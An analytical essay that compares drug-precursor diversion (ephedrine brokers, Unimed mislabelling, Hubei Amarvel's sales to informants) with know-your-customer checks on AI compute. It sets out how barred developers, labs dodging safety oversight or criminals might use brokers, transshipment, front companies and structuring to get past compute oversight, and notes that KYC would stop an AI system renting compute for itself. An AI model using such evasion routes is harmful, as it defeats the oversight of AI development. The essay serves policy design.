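# What drug-precursor diversion suggests about evading customer checks on AI computing

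## What are precursor controls and customer checks on AI computing, and why compare them?

A drug precursor is a chemical used to make a drug. Most long-controlled precursors also have large lawful markets, so governments allow the trade and try to prevent diversion, which is the movement of a good or service from a lawful channel to a prohibited user or use. They do this mainly by making sellers and customs authorities check who is buying. Computing power for training and running AI models, or compute, now raises a similar problem, because the chips that train a translation system can also train a model that a government does not want a foreign army to have. Researchers, companies and lawmakers have therefore turned to know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which require a seller to identify a customer, verify the identity and judge the risk of the sale. Drug traffickers have spent more than thirty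 years getting past similar checks, and their methods might also work on companies that sell or rent compute.

### Why governments monitor these chemicals instead of banning them

The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), a body of thirteen independent experts in Vienna, monitors how countries carry out the UN drug treaties. In the foreword to INCB's *Precursors and Chemicals Frequently Used in the Illicit Manufacture of Narcotic Drugs* (2021), its president at the time, Cornelis de Joncheere, wrote that the chemicals "cannot simply be prohibited" because they have so many legitimate uses, although he had first equated "no chemicals" with "no drugs". The European Commission lists pharmaceuticals, cosmetics, textiles, oil refining and food among the industries that depend on them. INCB's *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025), a presentation to the chemical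 industry, reports that INCB's notification system monitored shipments of 32,000 tons and 5 billion litres of controlled precursors in 2024.

Precursors are dual-use inputs, meaning goods or services that have ordinary lawful uses but can also serve a harmful or prohibited one. Governments are willing to ban inputs that have no such lawful use. A "designer precursor" is a close chemical relative of a controlled precursor, made deliberately to evade the controls. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed merging the EU's two precursor regulations into one. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) described the plan as a response to changing drug markets and to the paperwork the present rules create. According to the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC 2026), the proposal would make trade in designer precursors unlawful from the outset. Researchers could still handle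 small quantities if they notified the authorities five days beforehand. Governments rely on monitoring when a ban would disrupt too much lawful use. AI chips have many lawful uses, so in this respect they are like acetone and not like designer precursors.

### Article 12 of the 1988 convention

The system is based on the UN's 1988 convention against drug trafficking, to which 191 states and the European Union belong. Article 12 of the convention covers precursors, using two lists (UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), 1988). Table II consists largely of bulk solvents and acids. *Substances in Tables I and II of the 1988 Convention*, an older copy of the lists from the Organization of American States (OAS), includes acetone, toluene and sulphuric acid in that table. Table I includes ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which drug companies put into medicines, and has grown a good deal since that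 copy was made.

A government or INCB can propose a new entry. INCB then assesses the chemical and must weigh how widely it is used lawfully, how important those uses are, and how easily both lawful users and traffickers could switch to something else. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of 53 governments, then decides. At least 36 of them must vote in favour, and control begins 180 days after the UN communicates the result, according to UNODC's *Scheduling Procedures under the International Drug Control Conventions* (2020). In March 2024 the Commission voted to add eighteen chemicals. Control began that December, bringing the total to 51, according to INCB's *Precursors, Chemicals and Equipment Frequently Used in the Illicit Manufacture* (2025).

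Governments must monitor international trade in chemicals in either table, working with manufacturers, importers, exporters, wholesalers and retailers, who must report suspicious orders. INCB broadly defines a suspicious order as one of "questionable, dishonest or unusual character or condition" that gives reason to believe the chemical will end up in illicit manufacture. Governments must also have the power to seize such chemicals. They must require accurate labels and shipping papers that name the exporter, the importer and, when available, the consignee (the party who takes delivery), and ensure that traders keep those papers for at least two years.

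Article 12 allows but does not require governments to license the makers and distributors of listed chemicals and to stop them from building up more stock than their business needs. It also exempts pharmaceutical preparations. The obligations are therefore firmer at the border than inside a country, and by 2021 INCB was describing diversion as increasingly domestic.

The last element is the pre-export notification, a message that an exporting country's authority sends to the importing country's authority before a chemical is shipped. Exporting governments must send this notice for Table I chemicals to any country that has formally requested it. By November 2024, 122 governments had done so, according to INCB, some of them for chemicals in both tables. Since 2006, national authorities have sent the notices through PEN Online, a platform that INCB runs.

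### One lawful shipment

Suppose a manufacturer in the European Union sells a ton of pseudoephedrine to a company in Indonesia that makes cold remedies. *Council Regulation (EC) No 111/2005* (2005), which the EU has amended several times, sets the rules for such a sale.

The buyer may order directly or through a broker, who arranges the sale, often without holding the goods. Pseudoephedrine is in the EU's strictest category for raw chemicals, so the manufacturer and any broker established in the EU must each have a licence. The national authority that grants the licence considers the applicant's competence and integrity, including any record of serious crime. If the order looks unusual in a way that suggests diversion, the manufacturer must tell the authority immediately.

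If nothing looks wrong, the manufacturer applies for an export authorisation. The application lists the names and addresses of the exporter, the importer, anyone else involved in the shipment and the "ultimate consignee". It also gives the chemical, its weight, the expected date, the means of transport and the points where it will leave the EU and enter Indonesia. The authority in the exporter's country sends this information to its Indonesian counterpart as a pre-export notification.

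The Indonesian authority then has 15 working days to reply. It can check that the importer exists and holds whatever permit local law requires. It can also compare the order with the country's "annual legitimate requirement", an estimate of lawful need that governments file with INCB for a few of the most sensitive chemicals. That yardstick is uneven: according to INCB, more than 45 countries and territories have estimates on file that are over ten years old. If the Indonesian authority warns that the shipment may be meant for illicit manufacture, the exporting authority has grounds to refuse it. If it sends no such warning, the exporting authority may approve the export once the 15 days have run out. (The UK government (2026), which runs its own version of these rules, tells exporters to allow at least 17 working days.)

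Under the EU rule, silence therefore counts as consent, so an unopened notification has the same effect as a careful check that found nothing. INCB reports that importing authorities had viewed 85 per cent of the roughly 500,000 notifications that authorities had sent through PEN Online by July 2025. In the year to November 2024, importing authorities objected to only 8 per cent of about 34,400 notifications, mostly for administrative reasons, and most of the shipments they objected to later went ahead.

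Once the authorisation is granted, the manufacturer presents it to customs, where officials add the transport details and stamp it. The document travels with the goods, which must leave within six months, and the manufacturer keeps the records for three years. The paperwork follows the chemical only as far as the ultimate consignee, which the regulation defines as whoever takes delivery. The Council of the European Union notes that this may not be the end user, the person or organisation that finally uses the chemical.

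Small quantities of the more common chemicals are exempt from much of the procedure. *Licensing and registration of operators*, from Ireland's medicines regulator, the HPRA, requires registration and a customer declaration only above certain yearly amounts, such as 50 kg for acetone or toluene and 100 kg for sulphuric acid. Any such threshold encourages structuring, which means splitting one large purchase into several that each fall below it.

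### Buying chips and renting them

A developer who wants to train a large AI model can buy specialised chips and install them in a data centre, or rent time on somebody else's. Few can afford to buy and install their own. In October 2023, Egan and Heim argued in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that the cost of owning data centres had made renting a central part of AI development. Compute providers are companies that rent out processing power, usually from data centres they own or lease, and most of them are cloud companies. A customer may also rent through a reseller, a company that buys access to computing from a provider and sells it on.

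Chips are goods, traded and shipped much as chemicals are. A broker can arrange the sale, and a shipper can use transshipment, sending the goods through a third country on the way to their real destination. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Its rules rate a chip partly by total processing performance (TPP), which can be summed across chips. Egan and Heim called such controls necessarily blunt, because an exporter can't take back a chip or control how its owner uses it once it has left the country.

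Rented compute works differently. The customer never holds the hardware, and the provider can cut off access at any moment. The provider also knows how much each customer uses, because it bills by the chip-hour, and chip-hours convert into an estimate of the arithmetic a customer has done:

operations = number of chips × seconds × operations per second per chip × share of that speed actually achieved

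Egan and Heim wanted the threshold for their scheme set in total operations, so that ordinary customers would fall well below it and the developers of the most capable models would not. For example, ten thousand chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second and running for 90 days at 40 per cent of that speed, would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Egan and Heim also wanted governments to revise the threshold regularly, since training methods become more efficient.

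### What a KYC check consists of

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks began in banking as a way to establish who a client really is. As banks practise it, the check has four parts, which apply fairly easily to AI computing, for example when a company asks to rent several thousand chips for three months.

The provider first establishes the customer's identity by checking that the company exists and that the person signing can act for it. Egan and Heim point out in a footnote that this would also stop an AI system from renting computing for itself, since it is not a legal entity. The provider then identifies the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. This step is needed because a front company, which poses as the buyer to hide the real one, may have a genuine registration and pass the identity check. Third, the provider asks what the customer wants the chips for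 and considers whether the answer fits what else it knows. For example, it should question an order for a large training cluster from a two-person furniture importer. Finally, the provider keeps reviewing its customers, because a harmless customer may later have a new owner or a very different pattern of use.

Egan and Heim also proposed duties towards the state. Providers would keep records, look for fraud, report customers who match the government's high-risk profile, and refuse anyone the government has barred. At the time, no US rule required cloud companies to verify customers' identities before renting them advanced AI computing, though the law has since changed.

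### Three kinds of evader

Customers who might want to evade such a check differ in ways that affect how far the evidence from drug-precursor diversion applies to them.

A developer barred by export controls, such as a Chinese company to which US firms may not sell advanced chips, has to hide who it is. It probably has the most money of the three, perhaps with state backing, and it can spend years setting up companies and supply routes. It also needs a lot of compute. Egan and Heim thought that a small number of controlled chips in China would not in itself be a strategic concern, but warned that buyers could pool many small lots.

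A developer avoiding safety oversight may not need to hide its identity. It could be a well-known firm with real offices and investors, and it would pass the first two parts of a KYC check honestly. It needs to conceal the size or purpose of a training run. Almost by definition, it needs a large amount of computing, since rules of the kind Egan and Heim proposed apply only above a threshold. It is probably the least patient of the three, because a model that arrives a year late may have lost most of its commercial value. It also has a reputation to protect and employees who might talk.

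A criminal group is the closest to a drug trafficker in its habits. It is used to working with false papers and disposable companies, and exposure would harm it less than it would harm a firm with a reputation to protect. But its budget is likely to be smaller, and it may have little reason to train a large model when it could run or adapt someone else's. Egan and Heim left the running of finished models outside their scheme, so such a group might never face a check that it needed to evade.

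Drug traffickers seem to want a steady supply in moderate amounts. INCB describes an Indian investigation that pointed to about 3,500 kg of pseudoephedrine sent in 45 shipments over three years, or under 80 kg per shipment. A developer training a large model needs an enormous amount of computing within a few months, which is harder to buy quietly.

### Why the comparison is worth making, and where it may fail

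Precursor controls and customer checks on AI computing are worth comparing mostly because sellers are in a similar position in both trades. Nearly all customers are legitimate, and the state relies on private companies to notice the few who are not, even though those companies earn money from each sale they approve. Cefic, the European chemical industry's association, already uses the banks' term, saying that its companies apply the "know your customer" principle and cooperate with authorities over suspicious requests. Both trades also have long chains of intermediaries, so a seller may know its direct customer well but know nothing about the end user. Banking, where Egan and Heim looked for lessons, has all of these features too. Precursor control adds a long record of what happens when the product is an input and the harm depends on what somebody later makes with it.

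However, a cloud provider's relationship with its customer looks more like a bank's than a chemical supplier's. A bank can monitor an account and freeze it, while a supplier cannot track a drum of chemicals after it leaves on the lorry. If that difference is as large as it appears, we may learn a fair amount about chips from the record of drug-precursor controls, but rather little about rented computing.

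Harm also grows differently with quantity for precursors than for computing. In March 2025 authorities used PEN Online to stop three tons of a fentanyl precursor. Mishra (2026), in *UN drug alert stops shipment that could have made 1.6 billion lethal*, reports INCB's estimate that it would have yielded between 700 million and 1.6 billion doses. Three tons is a tiny fraction of the 32,000 that passed through the system the year before, so a precursor control can work nearly all the time and still let through enough to supply a market. A compute control can probably tolerate small leaks better, at least while the most capable models need very large training runs. Traffickers can also switch to a chemical that no treaty lists, while someone who needs advanced chips has no obvious equivalent.

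Precursor control also involves a second government. The Indonesian authority in the example can find out whether an Indonesian importer is real, which a manufacturer in Europe may struggle to do. Egan and Heim proposed a scheme for the United States alone and left agreement with other countries to later diplomacy, so a provider under their scheme would have to judge foreign customers largely on its own.

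The drug record is also incomplete. INCB cautions that seizure figures generally reflect how active the police and regulators were at the time. For 2023, 63 governments reported seizures of listed chemicals, and only 33 supplied any information about methods of diversion. Most knowledge of those methods comes from cases in which traffickers were caught and the country chose to report it.

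## How did traffickers disguise chemical purchases as lawful trade?

An official deciding whether to release a shipment of precursors needs to know the buyer, the destination, the contents and the intended use. Traffickers use brokers to hide the buyer, transshipment to hide the destination, mislabelling to hide the contents, and front companies, or genuine companies with a secret line of business, to hide the intended use. Most schemes combine several of these disguises because one often requires another. For example, a chemical shipped under a false name also needs a plausible company to receive it. Each disguise gets past a different check, and investigators have uncovered them by different means.

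### Brokers and the ephedrine trade of the 1990s

In the early 1990s Mexican traffickers were making large quantities of methamphetamine and needed far more ephedrine than Mexico's pharmaceutical companies could plausibly have ordered. INCB reported at the time that brokers arranged much of the supply. A broker, often in Europe, would place an order with a manufacturer in another country and give delivery instructions. The manufacturer therefore had a customer with a business address and the money to pay. If it asked who was buying, it got the broker's name, which was accurate but didn't identify who would end up with the ephedrine.

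In March 1994 US customs officers at Dallas–Fort Worth airport found 3.4 tons of ephedrine bound from Europe to Mexico City. The load was only passing through the United States, so luck played a large part in the discovery. Investigators traced the paperwork back and found a long series of similar consignments. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) estimated that traffickers had diverted well over 100 tons of ephedrine to Mexico in about eighteen months, which would make the Dallas load a few per cent of the total at most.

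The brokers got past the seller's identity check, and much of the law did not cover them. Article 12 does not name brokers among the traders it lists, and customs officers in a broker's own country never see the goods. The EU now licenses brokers, but only those established in the EU, and a broker can work from almost anywhere.

The best remedy was direct contact between the governments of the exporting and importing countries, which INCB pressed them to make routine through the pre-export notification. This works because officials compare what they know about the consignee without relying on the broker's reputation. Any customer check that examines only whoever signs the order has the same gap that the ephedrine brokers used, whatever the product.

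### Transshipment and free trade zones

A pre-export notification goes to the country named as the destination, so traffickers began to name a different country. In the late 2000s, as Mexico cut its lawful imports, large orders for ephedrine and pseudoephedrine began to come from African countries with small pharmaceutical industries. INCB suspected that the chemicals were ultimately bound for Mexico and Central America. In Operation Crystal Flow, which INCB coordinated, governments examined shipments of the two chemicals to Africa, the Americas and western Asia between January and September 2008 and stopped close to 50 tons.

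In such a scheme, everyone at the exporting end can follow the rules. The manufacturer has a real order, and the exporting authority sends an accurate notification to the country named on the form. The weak point is the importing authority, because the export can go ahead if nobody there replies. After the consignee takes delivery, the chemicals leave that country under new papers, and the original exporter has no further role.

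Officials can expose disguised purchases by comparing the size of an order with the lawful need of the country importing it. Several tons of pseudoephedrine is an ordinary order for a country with large makers of cold remedies, but far too much for a country with none. Officials can make this comparison without knowing anything about the traffickers, their companies or their methods, so it is unusually hard for traffickers to prepare for. However, it requires an up-to-date estimate of lawful need.

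Free trade zones give traffickers a similar opportunity even in countries with capable regulators. In these areas, often at ports, companies can land, store and re-export goods without going through ordinary customs procedures. INCB ran Operation Insight to make governments aware of how traffickers could divert chemicals through the zones. The operation is good evidence that INCB considers them vulnerable, but not of how much traffickers divert through them. INCB's report for 2023 also devoted a chapter to territories in conflict or under dispute, where the state may be too weak to control chemicals at all.

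### Mislabelling: the four Unimed shipments

The best-documented case of mislabelling is that of Zhenli Ye Gon, a Chinese-born businessman with Mexican citizenship who owned Unimed Pharm Chem, a Mexico City company that imported and brokered pharmaceuticals. The fullest account is *In Re the Extradition of Zhenly Ye Gon*, by the US magistrate judge John Facciola (2011). Facciola had to decide only whether there was enough evidence (probable cause) to send Ye Gon to Mexico for trial, and did not rule on guilt. Ye Gon has maintained that the chemicals were for legitimate prescription drugs (El Universal, 2016).

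Unimed began as a lawful importer. Between 2003 and July 2005 it imported 33.875 tons of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine with permits from COFEPRIS, Mexico's health regulator. In 2004 the government concluded that the country was importing much more of these chemicals than it needed for medical use. On 1 July 2005 COFEPRIS removed Unimed and seven other companies from its list of authorised importers.

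Facciola found that Unimed kept importing chemicals labelled with false names. A shipment reached the port of Manzanillo on 5 December 2005, and company officials, including Ye Gon, certified it as 20,000 kg of a chemical whose name matches no recognised substance. Mexican analysts identified it as a controlled relative of pseudoephedrine. About 29,400 kg more of the same substance arrived under the same false name on 3 January 2006, and a third shipment of it arrived in July under a different name. Customs officers sampled all three shipments and then released them, two to Unimed's warehouse and one to a plant that Ye Gon had built in Toluca. The authorities did not seize a shipment until November 2006, when they took 19,797 kg that was also falsely labelled.

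The first two shipments came to 49,400 kg, nearly one and a half times as much as Unimed had imported lawfully in the previous two and a half years. Unimed no longer had permission to import pseudoephedrine or related controlled chemicals. The false names got the shipments through anyway, because a clerk reading the declaration would have seen no sign that a permit was needed.

Yet the laboratory was right every time. The control failed somewhere between the test result and the goods' release from the warehouse, and eleven months passed between the first sample and the seizure. Facciola gives no reason for the releases. Slow laboratory work would fit the dates, and so would corruption or a decision to release the goods and track them. Each would call for a different remedy. Mislabelling is the easiest disguise to disprove, because testing one sample is enough, but the test is of little use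 if nobody can hold the goods until the result arrives.

### Front companies and false purposes

Unimed took delivery of the chemicals and processed them itself, so it was not a front company in the narrow sense. In 2003 it was the fifth largest of Mexico's nineteen importers of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine. A year later it had more than doubled its imports and ranked third of twenty-three. It would have been more useful to a trafficker than a front, because a know-your-customer check in 2004 would have found a licensed pharmaceutical business with premises, chemists and a growing trade.

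According to Facciola, the company concealed its purpose. In September 2003, while its import permit was still valid, Unimed signed a contract with a Chinese manufacturer, Chifeng Arker, for at least 50 tons a year of an intermediate chemical and technical help in turning it into pseudoephedrine. Unimed never had a permit to manufacture pseudoephedrine. It began work on the Toluca plant in October 2005, three months after it lost the right to import, and had the plant running by April 2006. Workers said the plant produced about 600 kg of white powder a day, which Ye Gon or a driver took away in the evening. Ye Gon told only a few trusted employees what the plant was really doing.

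Unimed reported no income from any of this. An accountant could not get complete sales figures, and former employees described envelopes of cash. In this respect Unimed did act as a front company, because the paper trail ended with its respectable name and no regulator could see who bought the powder.

The scheme used a second false name, this one for the seller. The shipping papers named the supplier as Emerald Import & Export of Hong Kong, and Ye Gon confirmed this to Mexican customs under oath. Chinese authorities later reported that no company of that name was registered in Hong Kong. Facciola found that a Mexican money exchange had sent about $2 million to Chifeng Arker in three payments, whose dates matched deliveries supposedly from Emerald. Ye Gon said in 2007 that the fourth shipment had come from Chifeng Arker. A search of the Hong Kong register before the first container was unloaded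 would have exposed the false name. Nothing in Facciola's findings suggests that anyone made that search before customs released the goods.

Ye Gon's dealings with the money exchanges are the closest thing in the case to a modern KYC check. He told one exchange, which was changing or transferring hundreds of thousands of dollars a week for him, that the money came from a company that produced raw materials for veterinary medicines and that the transfers paid the company's suppliers. Much of the money did go to suppliers, according to Facciola, but they were supplying the Toluca plant. The explanation was close enough to the truth that the payments would have seemed to confirm it. A false purpose is hard to detect because there is no sample to test and a competent liar picks a purpose that would produce the same invoices as the real one.

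Unimed lost its permit because of a comparison between national imports and medical need, before any of the four shipments had arrived. The government did not have to prove anything against the company. After the seizure in November 2006, former employees described the plant, and payment records linked Unimed to the supplier in China. In March 2007, police searched Ye Gon's house in Mexico City and found 205.6 million US dollars in cash in a locked room off the main bedroom.

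The United States charged Ye Gon in July 2007 and later accused him of conspiring to aid the manufacture of methamphetamine for import from Mexico. Prosecutors asked to drop the case in 2009, after a key witness recanted, according to The Washington Times (2011). Judge James Turk wrote in *Zhenli Ye Gon v. Eric Holder, Jr., et al* that the court dismissed the charges with prejudice, which means prosecutors can't bring them again. In the same opinion, Turk rejected Ye Gon's challenge to his extradition. The United States returned Ye Gon to Mexico in October 2016 to face twelve charges.

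In July 2026 a Mexican federal judge sentenced Ye Gon to fifteen years and a day in prison for money laundering (Wachauf, 2026, *Dan 15 años de cárcel al empresario Zhenli Ye Gon*). The case involved about $33 million in cash that he had moved to tax havens through a money exchange, on behalf of a property company. *FGR obtiene condena de 15 años de prisión contra Zhenli Ye Gon* (Hernández, 2026) describes the sentence as his first conviction and adds that other criminal cases remain open. Investigators said the money came from selling chemicals. But more than nineteen years after the police search, no court had convicted him of importing them, so the account of the four shipments still rests on a finding of probable cause.

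### When the seller knows

All of these schemes make sense only if a seller, or at least an official, would have stopped the sale had they known the truth. Chifeng Arker's contract with Unimed, by contrast, openly provided for the production of pseudoephedrine, and even for help in designing the workshop, which is legal if the customer holds the right permit. Unimed had no permit, but Facciola's findings do not establish whether the Chinese company knew that. A seller in that position can make the sale without lying to anyone, as long as it doesn't ask about the permit.

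Hubei Amarvel Biotech, a chemical manufacturer in Wuhan, went much further. In November 2022 one of its sales representatives began negotiating with a DEA informant who claimed to be a fentanyl trafficker in Mexico with operations in the United States. The indictment, *United States of America v. Hubei Amarvel Biotech Co., Ltd*, from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, quotes the informant telling her that he was making fentanyl, and her replying that she knew. In January 2023 a DEA agent collected the first package, which held just under three kilograms of precursors for fentanyl and methamphetamine.

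Two months later Qingzhou Wang, the company's principal executive, and Yiyi Chen, its marketing manager, flew to Bangkok to meet a second informant posing as the first one's boss. The informant told them that several American customers had died. They then agreed to sell about 210 kg of fentanyl precursors, for which the DEA paid a deposit of about $5,000 in March and some $41,000 in cryptocurrency in April. The informant said the chemicals would make 50 to 55 kg of fentanyl, which prosecutors estimated could contain about 25 million deadly doses. By the end of April the shipment had reached a warehouse near Los Angeles, although the buyers had asked for New York. The sales representative explained that New York had become strict about checking precursors, "so for the sake of safety, this time it is sent to California".

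Wang and Chen next travelled to Fiji to discuss an order of several tons. Fiji expelled them on 8 June 2023 and the DEA arrested them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Charges Against China-Based Chemical Manufacturing Companies*. A New York jury convicted both in February 2025. Chen received a 15-year prison sentence that August, and Wang received 25 years in September (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Two Chinese Chemical Company Executives Sentenced To 25 And 15 Years*, 2025). The indictment also charged the company and the sales representative, whom prosecutors know only by aliases. Inner City Press (2025), a court-reporting site, noted that the docket listed no lawyer for either the company or the representative.

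Amarvel had little need to disguise the buyer or the purpose, because as the seller it was the only party that might have objected. A foreign manufacturer may lawfully send controlled precursors to the United States if it works with a DEA-registered American company, which must report where its chemicals come from. The indictment alleges that Amarvel never registered as an importer and that DEA databases show no shipment from it to any registered buyer. It stayed outside the system of customer checks. The remaining obstacle was customs inspection, which it evaded by mislabelling parcels. Its websites offered to change the chemical's name on the parcel and showed packaging for dog food, nuts and motor oil.

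A duty to check customers does not stop a seller like Amarvel, because the duties in Article 12 only work if a trader would rather lose a sale than supply a trafficker. Amarvel would have falsified a longer questionnaire too. A chip dealer or compute provider that wanted a forbidden customer's money would do the same, so a KYC rule also needs a way to find out which sellers are applying it.

Informants got into Amarvel's business by posing as customers. A complicit seller has to decide whether a stranger who says he is a criminal really is one, and Amarvel made some effort to check. Its executives wanted to meet their buyers in person, and in Bangkok they held back on offering technical help with fentanyl production until the two sides had done more business together. The informants passed these checks over about seven months by being patient, telling a plausible story and paying on time.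 This is slightly uncomfortable for anyone who puts much faith in customer checks, because a patient impostor with a budget can pass them, whether that impostor is an informant or a criminal.

Online selling made Amarvel easy to find. Besides its main site, the company ran a group of linked storefronts, which advertised a fentanyl precursor as a "Mexico hot sale" and promised "100% stealth shipping". Investigators can find such open advertisements as easily as new customers can, and US authorities eventually seized twelve of Amarvel's domain names and about $900,000 in cryptocurrency. According to INCB, only a small portion of the chemicals and equipment on sale on the ordinary web goes to illicit manufacture. Efforts to monitor these markets for suspicious advertisements began only in 2024.

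No trafficker ever received the 210 kg. The indictment's evidence about real customers comes largely from the company's own sales talk, such as tracking numbers that the representative sent for a "Sinaloa client" and shipping confirmations posted online. These may well be genuine, but people selling to a big new buyer have a reason to exaggerate. The case proves that Amarvel was willing to supply fentanyl makers, but it is weaker evidence of how much the company had already supplied.

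### How a record of caught cases misleads

The recorded cases are mostly schemes that failed, so we know how nearly all of them were detected. Each case shows that a method worked for a while, but nobody has counted the attempts, so we don't know how often the same method works. Readers of these cases may conclude that detection is normal, which the record can't support.

The Unimed case offers hardly any record of what happened to chemicals imported under valid permits. Mexico decided in 2004 that it was importing far more ephedrine and pseudoephedrine than it needed, and eight companies lost their authorisation as a result. If Mexico was right, somebody was probably diverting chemicals that had entered the country with genuine permits, correct labels and a real consignee. Yet Facciola treats the 33.875 tons that Unimed brought in before July 2005 as legal imports and does not identify any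 of it as diverted. The well-documented shipments came later, after the company had lost its permit and, on Facciola's account, had to start lying about what was in the drums.

Mislabelling is probably over-represented among known cases, because it leaves physical evidence that a laboratory can find years later. A licensed company that buys a normal amount of a correctly labelled chemical and misuses part of it leaves no such evidence, and this method may be more common than mislabelling. Undercover operations are similarly biased, because they find sellers who will deal with strangers and miss those who supply a few trusted clients and never advertise.

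The record also gives a distorted picture of where the trade happens. INCB warns that seizures often result from several countries working together, for instance when police let a shipment continue under surveillance to catch the recipient. So the amount a country seizes is a poor guide to its part in the trade. American cases are prominent because the DEA runs operations abroad and US prosecutors publish detailed accounts of them.

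The bias matters for the comparison with compute because it makes the disguises look weaker than they are. A regulator who copied only the means of detection in these cases would be prepared mainly for the kind of evader who already gets caught. The table sets out the four disguises, and its last column lists the means of detection that have worked at least once.

| Disguise | Question answered falsely | Check defeated | What exposed it |
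|---|---|---|---|
| Broker (ephedrine to Mexico, 1990s) | Who is buying? | The manufacturer's check on its direct customer | A chance find in transit, then enquiries between exporting and importing governments |
| Transshipment (pseudoephedrine through Africa, late 2000s) | Where is it going? | The importing country's review of the pre-export notification | Orders out of proportion to the country's medical need |
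| Mislabelling (Unimed, 2005–2006; Amarvel, 2022–2023) | What is it? | The import permit and customs inspection | Laboratory samples at Unimed; undercover purchases at Amarvel |
| Front company or false purpose (Unimed and Emerald, 2003–2007) | What is it for, and who is behind it? | Licensing, and the money exchange's questions about purpose | National import totals, a company register, payment records and former employees |

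## What happened when precursor controls were tightened?

Economists and health researchers have studied diversion by looking at the drug market instead of the traffickers who were caught. If a new rule keeps precursors away from drug makers, the drug should soon become scarcer, and its price, its purity and the number of related hospital admissions should change. The United States tightened its rules on methamphetamine precursors several times from 1989 onwards, so researchers could look for these changes after each date. The two main studies both found a large effect that had mostly disappeared within two years.

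### Methamphetamine in the western United States

Cunningham and Liu (2003) used counts of methamphetamine-related hospital admissions in three western states to examine four federal rules on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine. Admissions fell sharply after the rules of 1989, 1995 and 1997. The fourth rule failed. In *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*, the drug-policy researchers Reuter and Caulkins (2003) said this did not surprise them, because the rule was poorly targeted.

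Cunningham and Liu's study is an interrupted time series. Researchers using this method take a monthly count that begins well before the rule, fit a trend to it, and estimate how far the count departs from that trend once the rule takes effect. In its simplest form the model is:

admissions in a month = starting level + trend × months elapsed + jump when the rule begins + change in trend × months since the rule + random variation

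The jump measures the immediate effect, and the change in trend shows whether that effect grows or fades. Neighbouring months tend to be similar, and the model has to allow for this. Otherwise it would treat six low months in a row as six separate pieces of evidence, when they may amount to little more than one.

A sharp break on a date known in advance is good evidence that something happened at about that time. But the method can't identify the cause unless nothing else changed, and much else changed in 1989. That August, the Medellín traffickers assassinated the leading candidate for Colombia's presidency. The Colombian and US governments responded by attacking the cocaine trade, and American drug arrests and seizures reached record levels. Emergency departments then recorded about a third fewer cases involving heroin and marijuana, although neither drug is made with ephedrine. Reuter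 and Caulkins thought that some or even most of the fall in methamphetamine cases might have had the same unexplained cause.

Researchers usually address this problem by comparing the drug with others that the rule should not affect. Reuter and Caulkins compiled the following changes from around the time of each rule.

| Measure | 1989 rule | 1995 rule | 1997 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methamphetamine hospital admissions, western states (Cunningham and Liu) | −35% (California only) | −48% to −71% | −38% to −61% |
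| Methamphetamine cases in emergency departments, national | −40% | −31% | −33% |
| Cases involving other drugs in emergency departments, national | −25% | +6% | +4% |
| Deaths involving methamphetamine, six cities | +9% | −4% | −23% |
| Deaths involving cocaine or heroin, six cities | −26% | 0% | −3% |

After the 1995 and 1997 rules, methamphetamine cases in emergency departments fell by about a third while cases involving other drugs rose slightly, which is hard to explain without a cause specific to methamphetamine. The evidence of an effect in 1989 is much weaker, because almost everything fell together except methamphetamine deaths, which rose. Urine tests of people under arrest are also consistent with the 1995 rule having had an effect. In San Diego, the share of arrested men who tested positive for methamphetamine fell from 41 per cent in 1994 to 29 per cent in 1996. After the 1997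 rule, however, the share fell in only one of five western cities, San Diego.

Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, studied the US government's shutdown of major precursor suppliers in mid-1995. The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent. Hospital admissions fell by 50 per cent, admissions for treatment by 35 per cent and felony arrests for methamphetamine by 50 per cent. Use among people under arrest fell by 55 per cent, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no sign of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests came close to their old levels within eighteen months.

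The price figures are open to doubt. Reuter and Caulkins, using an official quarterly series, had found no price increase in 1995. Quarterly averaging could partly hide a spike of less than four months, but a tripling should still be visible, so at least one of the two series is probably unreliable for that year.

The two studies also support each other less than they seem to, because their most dramatic results describe the same few months. Cunningham and Liu credited the rule that began in August 1995, while Dobkin and Nicosia credited the closure of the suppliers. A monthly series can't separate two interventions that came so close together. Anyone designing customer checks would want to know which intervention produced the results, because the rule imposed a duty on all sellers, while the closures removed particular sellers.

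Reuter and Caulkins argued that a control's benefit depends more on its cumulative effect over time than on the size of the initial spike. By a rough calculation from Dobkin and Nicosia's figures, if admissions halve at once and then return to their earlier level in a straight line over eighteen months, the control yields a worthwhile but one-time reduction equal to 4.5 months of ordinary admissions (½ × 0.5 × 18).

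### Mexico's restrictions and a new production method

American states began to limit over-the-counter sales of pseudoephedrine medicines in 2004, and federal law followed in 2006. Methamphetamine use fell for a few years, as did the number of laboratories that police found, according to a medical review, *Oxytocin, a Novel Treatment for Methamphetamine Use Disorder*. But the share of Americans who had used the drug in the past year rose by 195 per cent between 2010 and 2018.

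Retail rules seem to have affected where people made methamphetamine more than how much of it they used. Nonnemaker, Engelen and Shive (2011), in *Are methamphetamine precursor control laws effective tools to fight the methamphetamine epidemic?*, found some evidence that the laws reduced domestic production. But they also found evidence that prices fell, purity rose and more people entered treatment, roughly the opposite of what a shortage should produce. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker (a different Cunningham) studied a law that made pseudoephedrine available only on prescription. They used data from places without such a law to estimate what would have happened if it had not passed, and compared the results with that estimate. The number of small laboratories fell but prices did not change, and they suggested that production had moved out of state.

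Much of the production had already moved to Mexico, which then tightened its own rules. Traffickers responded partly by ordering precursors through Africa. Small laboratories in the United States also multiplied again after Mexico's restrictions of 2008 and 2009, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Controls in each country therefore pushed some production into the other.

The more lasting response was a switch by Mexican producers to a process that did not need ephedrine or pseudoephedrine. It also let them work on a larger scale and make a purer drug. By 2010 most of the methamphetamine available in the United States was made this way, according to *The influence of transformations in supply on methamphetamine initiation*. American police seized 75 per cent more methamphetamine samples in 2019 than in 2014.

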